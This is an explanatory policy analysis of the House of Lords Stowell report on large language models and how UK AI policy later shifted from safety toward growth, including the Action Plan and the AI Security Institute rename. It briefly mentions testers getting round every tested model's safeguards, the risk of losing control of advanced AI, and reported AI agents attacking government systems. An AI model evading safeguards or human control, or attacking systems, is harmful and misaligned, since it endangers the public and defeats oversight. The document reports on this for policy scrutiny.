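# The Stowell report and the shift in UK AI policy from safety toward growth

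## What the report said about Sunak's AI policy

On 2 February 2024, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, published *Large language models and generative AI*, a long critique of how Rishi Sunak's Conservative government was handling artificial intelligence. It is called the Stowell report after the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston. It examined large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce and process language. The committee supported most of what the government was doing. But it wrote that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", meaning work on severe risks from the most capable models, and it asked them to rebalance.

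UK policy changed within about a year of the report. In January 2025 a new Labour government adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan aimed at growth, and a month later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Lords committee had asked for much more than growth, which matters both for judging how closely later policy resembled the report and for the separate question of whether the report helped cause it.

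### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a cross-party group from one House of Parliament that investigates a subject and makes recommendations. The government must respond to these (within two months, according to UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024)) but need not follow them. The committee behind this report covers media, digital policy and the creative industries. It had thirteen members, and its chair, a Conservative peer, was criticising a government of the same party.

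The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023. It heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, held roundtables with small and medium-sized businesses, and visited Google and UCL Business. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised the committee. It limited the inquiry to the next three years and to LLMs, which it treated as a manageable case study of generative AI.

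### What changed during 2023

The committee based its case on a series of government announcements. In March 2023 ministers published a White Paper setting out a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five non-statutory principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own sectors, and "central functions" inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would co-ordinate and support them. At the same time the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, a broad class of adaptable AI models that includes LLMs. In April it gave this Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million and a remit that was mostly about capability. The taskforce was to help the UK master the technology faster, encourage the use of safe models, and "ensure sovereign capabilities", meaning models or infrastructure that the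 UK controls and does not have to rent from foreign firms.

From June the announcements focused more on safety. Sunak said on 7 June that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety, and DSIT named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce on 18 June. On 7 July, the day the Lords inquiry opened, DSIT announced that it had disbanded the AI Council, an expert body set up in 2019 whose job included promoting AI's growth and adoption. In September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers said the new name reflected its role in evaluating risk. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the same week.

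The government confirmed at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade, including £100 million for the first two financial years. Most of the money was for safety research. The other parts of the taskforce's original mission, boosting public sector use of AI and strengthening UK capabilities, stayed in DSIT as policy functions.

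### The witnesses' dispute

Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had co-chaired a government review of AI in 2017 and sat on the AI Council until it closed. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 17 October, she described a "March pivot" after which the government had been "looking down the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought this was good as far as it went, but worried that the country was slipping on skills, education and retraining, and could not say whether it still had a functioning AI strategy. Jeremy Silver, the head of Digital Catapult, a publicly funded body that helps research reach the market, added that officials had left work in his organisation's areas to prepare the summit. The Open Data Institute complained in writing that the summit's agenda reflected a narrow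 view of risk, shaped mostly by large technology firms.

Some of this evidence was thin. Hall had lost her advisory role in the reshuffle. She cited a league table of AI readiness in which Singapore had pushed the UK from third place to fourth, but admitted that she hated league tables. Both she and Silver acknowledged that BridgeAI or other public programmes were still running, and Hall praised the continued funding of doctoral training centres. David Barber, who directs University College London's AI centre, gave the committee the opposite view of doctoral funding, calling a large drop in funded AI PhD places "alarming".

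The government's witnesses answered the criticism differently. At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's first hearing, on 12 September, Hogarth defended putting security first. He said there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge", which had to be addressed before "you can really start to think about the opportunities". Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, denied that the government's approach had become unbalanced. In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 28 November, she said she could see where the criticism came from, since her part of government had spent so much of the summer on the summit. But she said officials were still weighing short-term harms, longer-term dangers and "the massive opportunities" together.

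Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, followed her that afternoon and conceded more. He called the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy", because people will adopt AI only if it deserves their trust. According to the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of his session, Stowell asked whether he could at least acknowledge a shift in emphasis towards safety after the White Paper, and he replied, "I do acknowledge that." He blamed the tone of the government's communications more than its substance. He said that the terms of the AI Council's members had ended and that a body meeting quarterly was too slow for the subject, but he denied that the council had failed to give ministers relevant advice.

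The responsible minister accepted that the emphasis had moved, so the dispute was over how far. The committee's own figures support both sides. In 2023 the government committed £900 million, and then a further £500 million, to a supercomputer and other advanced computing. The £1.4 billion total is three and a half times AISI's budget for the rest of the decade, so it is hard to describe the government as retreating from AI's opportunities.

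The White Paper had promised regulators support from central functions, but eight months later the regulators who appeared before the committee did not seem to know what was happening with it. DSIT reported 23 staff across these functions, and its deputy director for AI regulation could not give the budget of the team assessing risk when a member asked. The committee attributed the delay to "prioritisation choices". This is probably the best evidence it had of an imbalance, though in this case ministers had neglected the everyday regulation of AI rather than growth.

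The committee agreed with Hall. It asked ministers to "recalibrate" their rhetoric and attention, to report more prominently on the ten-year National AI Strategy of 2021, and to give funding priority to responsible innovation and socially beneficial uses. It also wanted AISI to have advisers from outside security, including ethicists and social scientists.

### Why the committee tied safety to commerce

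The committee argued that growth would support safety, because a country cannot lead on AI safety for long without strong AI companies and universities. Moez Draief, managing director of the open-model company Mozilla.ai, told members that the skills people gain from working on commercial models are often those that safety work needs most. A country that neither builds nor tests models would lack those skills. The government would also struggle to recruit specialists if the best academics and founders took better offers abroad. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that the UK would probably lose influence over international standards if it fell behind in developing and using LLMs.

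Camrose argued the reverse, that safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation". Both claims can be true, in which case the disagreement is about which shortage is more pressing. The committee had little measurement on that question and relied on testimony, some of it from people whose organisations stood to gain from more support for industry. The point about recruitment is still plausible, since AISI needed technical staff whom companies also wanted.

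The trade publication Tech Monitor described a different objection when the report came out. Industry observers were surprised to hear the government called too cautious, because it had declined to legislate and was known for a hands-off approach. Carolina Sanchez, an assurance technologist at Cambridge Consultants, disputed the premise that safety holds back invention. She said that clear rules tend to speed up invention, but that regulators' procedures can slow it down.

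The Lords had accused ministers of a lopsided use of attention and money, not of over-regulating, so this reply does little to answer them. They agreed that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" was premature, but they thought the government was too relaxed about the most powerful models. They called its reliance on voluntary promises from a few firms naïve.

### Opportunity: compute, skills, spin-outs and a sovereign model

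The growth proposals began with compute, the hardware and infrastructure that advanced AI needs. The committee welcomed the new public money but thought the UK government would struggle to afford enough compute to keep pace with leading international competitors. It noted that Microsoft alone was putting £2.5 billion into UK data centres over three years. It therefore asked for incentives to attract private investment, and for researchers and smaller firms to have fair access to public facilities. Its skills proposals were more retraining for workers whom AI might displace and more secondments into government. It recommended supporting spin-outs, the companies that academics form to commercialise their research, through larger accelerator schemes, better licensing terms from universities and funding that would let them grow in the UK. It also called for a review of public funding for AI PhDs.

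Its proposal for a sovereign LLM was more tentative than a summary might suggest. The committee compared three ways for the government to obtain a model for its own use:

- Buying an existing commercial model would be quick and cheap, but would give the government too little oversight of safety and data, and leave it dependent on the supplier.
- Building one from scratch would give the most control, through the sort of expensive, high-risk research project that government tends to do badly.
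- Commissioning an outside developer to build a model to government standards, then running it on secure public infrastructure, would carry less risk than either.

Epoch, a research group, estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM would cost $300–600 million, while renting enough computing power to train one would cost $40–100 million. The committee preferred a commissioned model, but recommended only that the government explore "the options for and feasibility of" acquiring a sovereign capability. Camrose saw the advantages in principle but wanted to wait for evidence. Sovereign capability had already been part of the taskforce's remit in April 2023, before its work turned to safety.

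### Risk: what the committee judged likely

The other half of the rebalance was "a more deliberate focus on near-term risks". The committee compared risks using the scale in the government's National Risk Register, which grades events by deaths, casualties and economic damage. It treated existential risk separately.

| Risk | What it covers | The committee's judgement | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
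| Near-term security harms | Cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material, disinformation | The most immediate risks over three years, with minor to moderate impacts (up to 200 deaths on the Register's scale) | Expand existing protections quickly, with industry |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths, or damage in the tens of billions of pounds | "not likely within three years", but not ruled out | Publish warning indicators and routes to catastrophe as an immediate priority |
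| Existential risk | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten | Keep monitoring, without being distracted from nearer problems |

The committee thought LLMs would make existing crimes cheaper and easier in the near term, before they made new ones possible. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. He also said that models' safeguards were stopping only 15 per cent of disinformation-related prompts. When the committee asked the government whether it was expanding its countermeasures, the government listed its workstreams but declined to give details. The committee asked for a public register of AI risks, covering bias and other social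 harms as well as security.

The committee's examples of catastrophic risk were an LLM that helps someone release a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools that act with some autonomy, and the failure of a model connected to critical infrastructure. Members worried that such a catastrophe might come without warning. McLean told them that she could describe every step by which a single case of swine flu might become a pandemic. There was not yet an "engineer's description" of how AI might lead from the present to a catastrophe, so there was nothing to base warnings on. The committee asked AISI to supply one, to find ways of tracking openly released models, and to develop the benchmarks for mandatory tests. Even with the rebalance, AISI would have had more work on extreme risk.

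Of the three judgements, the committee was most confident in the one on existential risk, which has the weakest support. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the LLM company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from these models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that LLMs were only "a piece of the puzzle" and could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that. Some surveys of the industry put the chance of human-level intelligence by 2035 at 10 per cent. The committee concluded that existential risk was remote, but did not show how it had arrived at a ten-year figure. It was also nearly certain that the worst outcome would not happen, which is a little odd given that it reported that no one has warning indicators for the less severe one.

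### Tests, regulators, competition and copyright

The committee wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would share the results with the government, which would gain powers to require safety changes, suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to take it down. Members distrusted voluntary agreements because the turmoil over OpenAI's governance in late 2023 had shown that the executives who make such promises can change overnight, and because the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. Such powers would normally need an Act of Parliament. The committee did not say how that would fit with its reluctance to legislate for LLMs, though a short bill on testing might not count as the "extensive" legislation it opposed.

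The committee also examined whether regulators could do what the White Paper expected of them. It wrote to ten regulators and found large differences between them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased AI systems, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The committee recommended giving the main regulators standard powers to gather information and audit AI systems, with sanctions serious enough to deter wrongdoing.

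The report asked the government to make open, competitive markets an explicit aim of AI policy. It also asked for better safeguards inside DSIT and the regulators against regulatory capture, where officials come to serve the firms they oversee. The concern about capture was connected to the complaint about safety, because several witnesses suspected that leading developers talked about distant catastrophes to encourage strict rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Some of these witnesses had interests of their own, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned against a "government-protected cartel". The committee declined to favour either open or closed models.

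The report used some of its strongest language on copyright. Developers had trained models on books, journalism and other protected work without permission or payment, and the government was waiting for the courts to decide whether this was lawful. Rob Sherman of Meta thought the courts could take a decade or more. The committee told ministers to publish their own view of the law, and to prepare legislation if talks on a voluntary code had not settled the matter by spring 2024. It also wanted rightsholders to have a way to check whether their work was in the training data.

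### The "goldrush" headlines

Much of the coverage reported only what the committee said about AI's opportunities. LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI* (2024), a Press Association story on the radio station's website, had a headline about missing out on a tech "goldrush". Silicon UK's *Lords: UK Risks Missing Out On AI ‘Goldrush’* and MLex's *UK could miss 'AI goldrush'* emphasised the same risk. UKAuthority's *Lords urge government to be less cautious about AI* was even more one-sided, given that the committee had asked for compulsory tests and powers to recall models.

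The journalists' theme came from Stowell's own statement to the press. She used the word "goldrush", which is absent from the report's executive summary, and warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks" and becoming distracted by "sci-fi end-of-the world scenarios". She also spoke about cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation, market dominance and copyright, but none of these reached the headlines. LBC's version mentions the mandatory tests well down the story, in a subordinate clause.

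Articles sometimes described the report more fairly than their headlines did. Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs* went on to describe a shift towards immediate problems such as copyright infringement and misinformation. Coverage for lawyers was fuller, with SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) mentioning opportunities and near-term risks in the same sentence. *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (Antoniou, 2024) listed regulatory supervision, risk mitigation and copyright protection alongside support for innovation. Parliament's own summary for the public included opportunity as one of five priorities.

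DSIT answered the criticism the same day, ahead of the government's formal reply. "We do not accept this," a spokesperson said in a statement carried by LBC. The spokesperson cited a newly announced AI Opportunity Forum and the millions of pounds going into AI for healthcare, education and business. The spokesperson also said the UK had spent more than any other government on safety research. The statement did not mention mandatory tests or copyright.

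## How the 2025 growth plan compares with the report's recommendations

Labour won the general election of July 2024, five months after the Stowell report came out. Within days the new science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned an AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk science. According to ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption*, he was to deliver his recommendations in September, and DSIT would set up a unit to carry them out. The government published the plan and its response on 13 January 2025. Kyle told Parliament that day, in a statement titled *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the UK had "led the world on AI safety" and now had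 a responsibility to lead on AI's opportunities as well.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has 50 recommendations in three parts. The first 30 cover what Clifford thought AI development needs: compute, data, skilled people and suitable regulation. The next 19 aim to get organisations to use AI, mostly in public services. The third part has one recommendation, to create a unit that would give the UK a stake in the most advanced AI companies. Clifford argued that the UK would lose more by investing too little than by investing too much. He reasoned that if AI progress slowed, the hardware and the people would still be useful, and if it continued, a country without a stake would have to leave the decisions to others.

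Osborne Clarke's *The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says that the government accepted all 50 recommendations. But the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) marks 47 "Agree" and two "Partially agree": recommendation 13, on a dataset of British media, and recommendation 21, on visas for graduates of leading AI universities. For recommendation 24, on copyright, it says only that the government has launched a consultation.

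Some of the agreement was also weaker than it looked. The government answered six recommendations on data with the same promise that DSIT would "explore" how to take them forward. Clifford wanted the government to require all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI-driven growth. Ministers agreed, but said departments would "request" this of regulators with significant AI activities. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (January 2026) reported that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Since many of those commitments were to explore or scope something, the figure is a poor guide to how much had changed.

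Neither the plan nor the response cites the Stowell report or mentions the committee. The plan's 19 footnotes refer to the Tony Blair Institute, the Startup Coalition, the French government and Clifford's interviews with business leaders, among others. Most footnotes support a statistic or an example, so Clifford could have read the Lords report closely without citing it. The plan and the report did share some sources of ideas. The Startup Coalition gave evidence to the committee, which also cited a paper by Tony Blair and William Hague in favour of a domestic AI capability.

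| Area | What the Stowell report asked for | What the Action Plan recommended | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Incentives for private investment; fair access for researchers and smaller firms | 1–6: expand public AI compute at least 20-fold by 2030; AI Growth Zones for data centres | Agree on expansion, differ on sharing it out |
| Skills | Retraining for displaced workers; secondments; a review of AI PhD funding | 14–22: tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030; 100 scholarships; lifelong learning | Mostly agree; no PhD review |
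| Spin-outs and start-ups | Larger accelerators; better university licensing terms; growth funding | 33, 38, 43 and 50: buy from start-ups and invest in them | Agree on funding; nothing on university terms |
| Sovereign capability | Explore commissioning an LLM for government use | 50: a unit to back UK companies at the frontier; no funding target | Differ |
| Regulators | Central support; standard powers to investigate and audit; real sanctions | 25–28: fund AI expertise; promote innovation and report on it yearly | Agree on resources, differ on purpose |
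| Competition | An explicit aim of AI policy; safeguards against regulatory capture | No recommendation | Differ, with some conflict |
| Copyright | Permission and payment; legislation if talks failed; a way to check training data | 24: data mining rules at least as competitive as the EU's; 13: a licensed media dataset | Conflict on priorities, agree on datasets |
| Mandatory model testing | Compulsory tests; powers to suspend or recall models | None; 23 asks for quick clarity on regulation | Differ |
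| AISI | Broader advisers; work on warning signs of catastrophe | 23: continue to support and grow it | Agree on support |

### Compute

The plan and the report are closest on compute. Clifford wanted the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, to grow at least 20-fold by 2030. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centre developers would get faster planning approval and better access to power. The committee had asked for broadly similar incentives because it doubted the government could afford enough hardware alone.

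Clifford's footnotes support that doubt. He assumed that AI's compute requirements would keep growing fourfold a year, so a 20-fold increase would cover only a little more than two years of growth and would not let public researchers keep up with the largest companies. He also expected each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing by 2030, which would make the expansion much cheaper than it sounds.

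Clifford's plan and the committee's report differ on who should get public computing power. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called equitable access "key", for small firms as well as researchers. Clifford thought that spreading compute thinly would achieve little. He wanted programme directors with a lot of autonomy to give large amounts to a few projects of national importance. A small university group working on an unfashionable topic would probably do better under the committee's approach.

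Labour's first decision on compute went against both the Stowell report and the 2025 plan. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of projects announced by the Conservatives, saying the previous government had never budgeted for them. This included £800 million for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, and it accounted for nearly all of the £1.4 billion that made it hard to accuse Sunak's government of neglecting AI's opportunities. If Labour was right about the budget, the committee's case for that accusation was stronger than it realised, though a new government has an obvious motive to criticise the last one. Clifford did not review general scientific computing, but he told ministers to settle the exascale question as soon as possible.

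The UK government later restored much of the money. By January 2026, it had committed £2 billion to the 20-fold expansion and £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. It had also opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026) put AI compute capacity at 21 exaFLOPs in 2025, up from 2 the year before, with a target of 420 for 2030. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.) Isambard-AI, which the Conservatives had chosen and funded in 2023, probably accounts for most of the increase. Reaching the 2030 target, a further 20-fold increase, will be harder.

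Ministers had designated five Growth Zones by the same date and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment. Much of that investment had not yet happened, and the government listed delivering the zones among its remaining tasks. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) said the money seemed to have arrived but doubted that the "plumbing" was keeping up.

### Skills and spin-outs

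On skills, the committee mainly asked for help for workers whom AI might displace. Only one of Clifford's nine recommendations on skills and talent, number 19, is mainly about these workers. The others concern specialists. He wanted a proper estimate of the skills gap (the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020), more AI graduates, and an internal headhunting team to bring a few elite researchers to the UK.

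The government's later actions were closer to what the committee had requested. By January 2026 its industry partners had delivered more than a million free AI courses, towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030, and ministers had set up a unit to study AI's effects on jobs. However, the number of courses delivered gives little indication of whether anyone at risk of losing a job had found a safer one.

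The plan offers less on doctoral funding. The committee wanted a review, but Clifford instead proposed 15 new fellowships for specialists in other fields who wanted to learn AI, and another 25 to keep an existing scheme at its current size. He also suggested a scholarship for undergraduates and master's students. The government considered extending this to PhD students, but the scholarship it launched is for master's students.

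The plan also does not mention the terms on which universities license research to their spin-outs, although the committee had raised the issue and Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, an accelerator that specialises in such companies. He concentrated on the government as a customer, and proposed that departments offer start-ups small, quick contracts for pilots and pay them for each round of a tender they got through.

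### Sovereign capability and competition

Both documents call for sovereign AI, but the committee meant a language model for the government's own use, while Clifford wanted the state to act as an investor. In recommendation 50, he proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies, help them get compute and data, and recruit founders from abroad. In return, the UK would receive some of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their technology.

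Recommendation 41 is closer to what the committee recommended. It calls for a system that could run language models for tens or hundreds of millions of exchanges between citizens and public services. But it allows the government to either develop or buy this system, and the committee had advised against buying an off-the-shelf model. The government agreed only to explore options and learn from countries such as Singapore.

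The investment unit now exists, with up to £500 million. By the January 2026 progress report, it had begun to fund datasets, including one for drug discovery, but its main work, backing companies, was still to come. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), updated in June, referred to a "growing focus on strategic and sovereign capabilities". But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote in October that the UK still had no developer of general-purpose models and depended on American and Chinese ones. The unit could hardly have ended that dependence in less than a year, and £500 million is small compared with what the leading companies spend.

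The plan's recommendations omit competition, which the committee had wanted to be an explicit aim of AI policy. Clifford wanted "national champions", and his models were Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s rather than the "invisible hand" of the market. The two aims are partly compatible, since a successful British company would add a competitor to a market that American firms lead. Clifford also wanted tenders that new entrants could win, and a range of hardware suppliers.

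The plan and the report conflict over how close the government should be to industry. UK Sovereign AI would choose companies and give them money, data and access to the national security community. The committee, worried about regulatory capture, had asked the government to include outside critics in the policy process and to state publicly, within six months of any high-profile AI appointment, that it had dealt with conflicts of interest. Neither the plan nor the government's response contains such safeguards.

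### Regulators

Clifford agreed with the committee that regulators lacked AI expertise and called some of the gaps urgent. The committee wanted them to have more expertise so that they could investigate AI systems and punish serious wrongdoing, whereas Clifford wanted them to help new products reach the market. Under his plan, they would set up sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, and publish figures such as how long they took to decide on licences. He suggested that, if this failed, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could license pilots and override the rules of individual sectors.

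A regulator without AI specialists, such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, would have to choose between promoting AI and investigating its harms, though a well-staffed one could do both. The plan would push an understaffed regulator towards promoting AI, because the regulator would have to report publicly on its work on growth but not on the harms it had investigated.

Regulation was also where the government made the least progress. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) counted only half of the regulatory recommendations as met after a year. Hersey (2026) asked whether regulators were holding the plan back or whether the plan had been too vague about what they should do. The government had given regulators access to two funds worth £12.5 million in total, but only one, worth £3.6 million, was specifically for AI capability. The progress report's account of regulation does not mention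 the standard audit powers the committee had requested.

### Copyright

Training a model involves text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of work. UK law allows this without a licence for non-commercial research, but not for commercial purposes. Clifford's recommendation 24 was to make the rules "at least as competitive as the EU", where companies can mine work commercially unless the rightsholder has opted out. Clifford complained that legal uncertainty was holding back innovation and the growth of the creative industries, while the committee objected that technology firms were making money from other people's work without asking or paying.

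The gap between them is narrower than this suggests, because the committee had not ruled out an opt-out. It said that creators must be able to exercise their rights "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis". To make this possible, it wanted developers to disclose what their web crawlers were collecting data for, and rightsholders to be able to check the training data. An opt-out is of little use to rightsholders who cannot find out whether a company has respected it. Clifford praised the EU for leaving rightsholders some control but asked for neither measure.

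The government had already proposed changing the rules on text and data mining before the plan came out, in a consultation published on 17 December 2024, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted. Under the government's preferred option, developers could have trained AI models on work they had lawful access to unless the rightsholder opted out.

Nearly two years later, commercial developers still needed permission. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that copyright made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told her that this was an overstatement. Developers can train on material that they own or have licensed. If they use anything else, the owners may sue them, but they are unlikely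 to have committed a crime. Narayan cited the law as a reason why the UK needed no ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, although his government had adopted a plan that treated the same law as an obstacle to innovation.

The courts have not settled the matter either. The closest case was Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped the part about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The committee had warned ministers not to wait for judges, who might decide cases on narrow grounds.

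The two documents agreed most on licensed data. The committee wanted the government to help create large, high-quality datasets that developers could pay to use, and Clifford's recommendation 13 was to create a copyright-cleared collection of British media. The government agreed only partially, but in June 2025 it announced a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. By January 2026, twelve institutions were piloting it, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum.

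### The promised law on powerful models

The plan does not recommend the compulsory tests the committee wanted for the riskiest models. Clifford asked ministers to support and expand AISI and to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models. He added that any regulation should protect the trust and collaboration AISI had built, which depended on companies letting it test their models voluntarily.

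The government's response to the plan went further than Clifford did. Labour had said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative programme, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The response promised to consult on such a law and to make AISI a statutory body. This brought Labour's stated policy closer to the committee's position than the Sunak government's had been.

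AISI received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review and had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026. But the progress report's account of regulation covers sandboxes, standards and funding without mentioning a bill, and Hersey wrote a few days later that the government was not planning any dedicated AI legislation.

Pressure for a bill grew in the autumn of 2026, after reports that AI agents made by American companies had attacked government systems in several countries. Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson said in September that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough. Narayan said a few weeks later that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

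Then, on 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Smith, who opposed the amendment, read it much more broadly. She said that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The amendment might cover a developer because, say, an energy company relied on its model. If Smith is right, ministers were seeking some of the powers that the Lords had requested, but to protect essential services rather than to check every dangerous model before release.

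In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including AISI's lack of a legal right to access models and the government's lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment. The Lords had asked the government to close almost the same gaps nearly three years earlier.

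Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He feared that companies would respond by withholding their best models from the UK, and officials worried that AISI would lose its early access to American systems. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

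There is a little evidence about this danger. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. In the EU, which has a dedicated AI law, the figure was 11 per cent. Rules may therefore reduce a country's access to models, but these averages may not apply to the few most powerful ones, which were those Reynolds was worried about. The Lords had warned in 2024 that the UK could become strategically dependent on a small number of foreign technology firms. By the end of 2026, a minister was using that dependence as the main argument against the compulsory tests the Lords had recommended.

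## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed

On 14 February 2025, a month after the Action Plan came out, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The institute, which tests advanced AI models, kept its initials, AISI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth.

### The announcement in Munich

In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Their examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would research crime jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry, including ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.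 The Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would help assess frontier models.

*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* gave some of the institute's findings. In 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. Kyle had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, but he assured companies that the tests were "not a barrier to market access". The Lords committee had wanted testing to be backed by powers to suspend the release of a dangerous model.

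The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the government would also use the company's Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with Claude to show how people use AI at work. The announcement mentioned no payments. Ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other developers. The new Sovereign AI unit had arranged the deal, which was a slightly strange first step for a unit meant to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign AI.

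### Did the work change?

Kyle said in the press release, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change." But Meyer wrote in Fortune that the institute was no longer watching for societal risks and no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI escaping human control. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) reported that the institute was adding crime to its existing work on existential risks.

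Meyer was wrong about human control, probably because he was writing before Kyle spoke in Munich. His article first appeared at one minute past midnight in London, and the press release does not mention loss of control. Kyle said that AISI's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic".

He repeated the concern ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Citing an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. His written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), contains the same passage. The institute's remit therefore still included the most severe risks.

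Meyer's case was stronger on societal risks. Kyle claimed in the written statement that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This was true of weapons and cyber-attacks, and Hogarth had put national security first when he spoke to the Lords in 2023. But Sunak's government had also asked the institute to look at how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, and AISI had invited grant applications on both subjects. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, had told the Lords inquiry that the institute would examine "societal harms" and work with professional ethicists. Kyle could fairly say that bias had never been the institute's main concern, but excluding it was still a change.

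Kyle told Onwurah in his letter that DSIT would handle the work on bias. It would continue to run the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and its programme on AI assurance, which covers methods of checking that a system is safe and responsible to use. Kyle did not say that either would test the most capable models for bias. AISI was better placed to do that because developers already gave it access to those models.

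### How the new remit fits the report

The changes match the Stowell report most closely on near-term security. The committee had called cyber-attacks and synthetic child sexual abuse material immediate risks, and Kyle gave the institute more work on both. But the committee had mainly asked the government and industry to expand existing protections quickly, whereas the criminal misuse team does research. The committee also wanted particular attention to disinformation before elections. The press release's four examples include neither that nor terrorism, though Kyle did mention people using AI to help plan violence.

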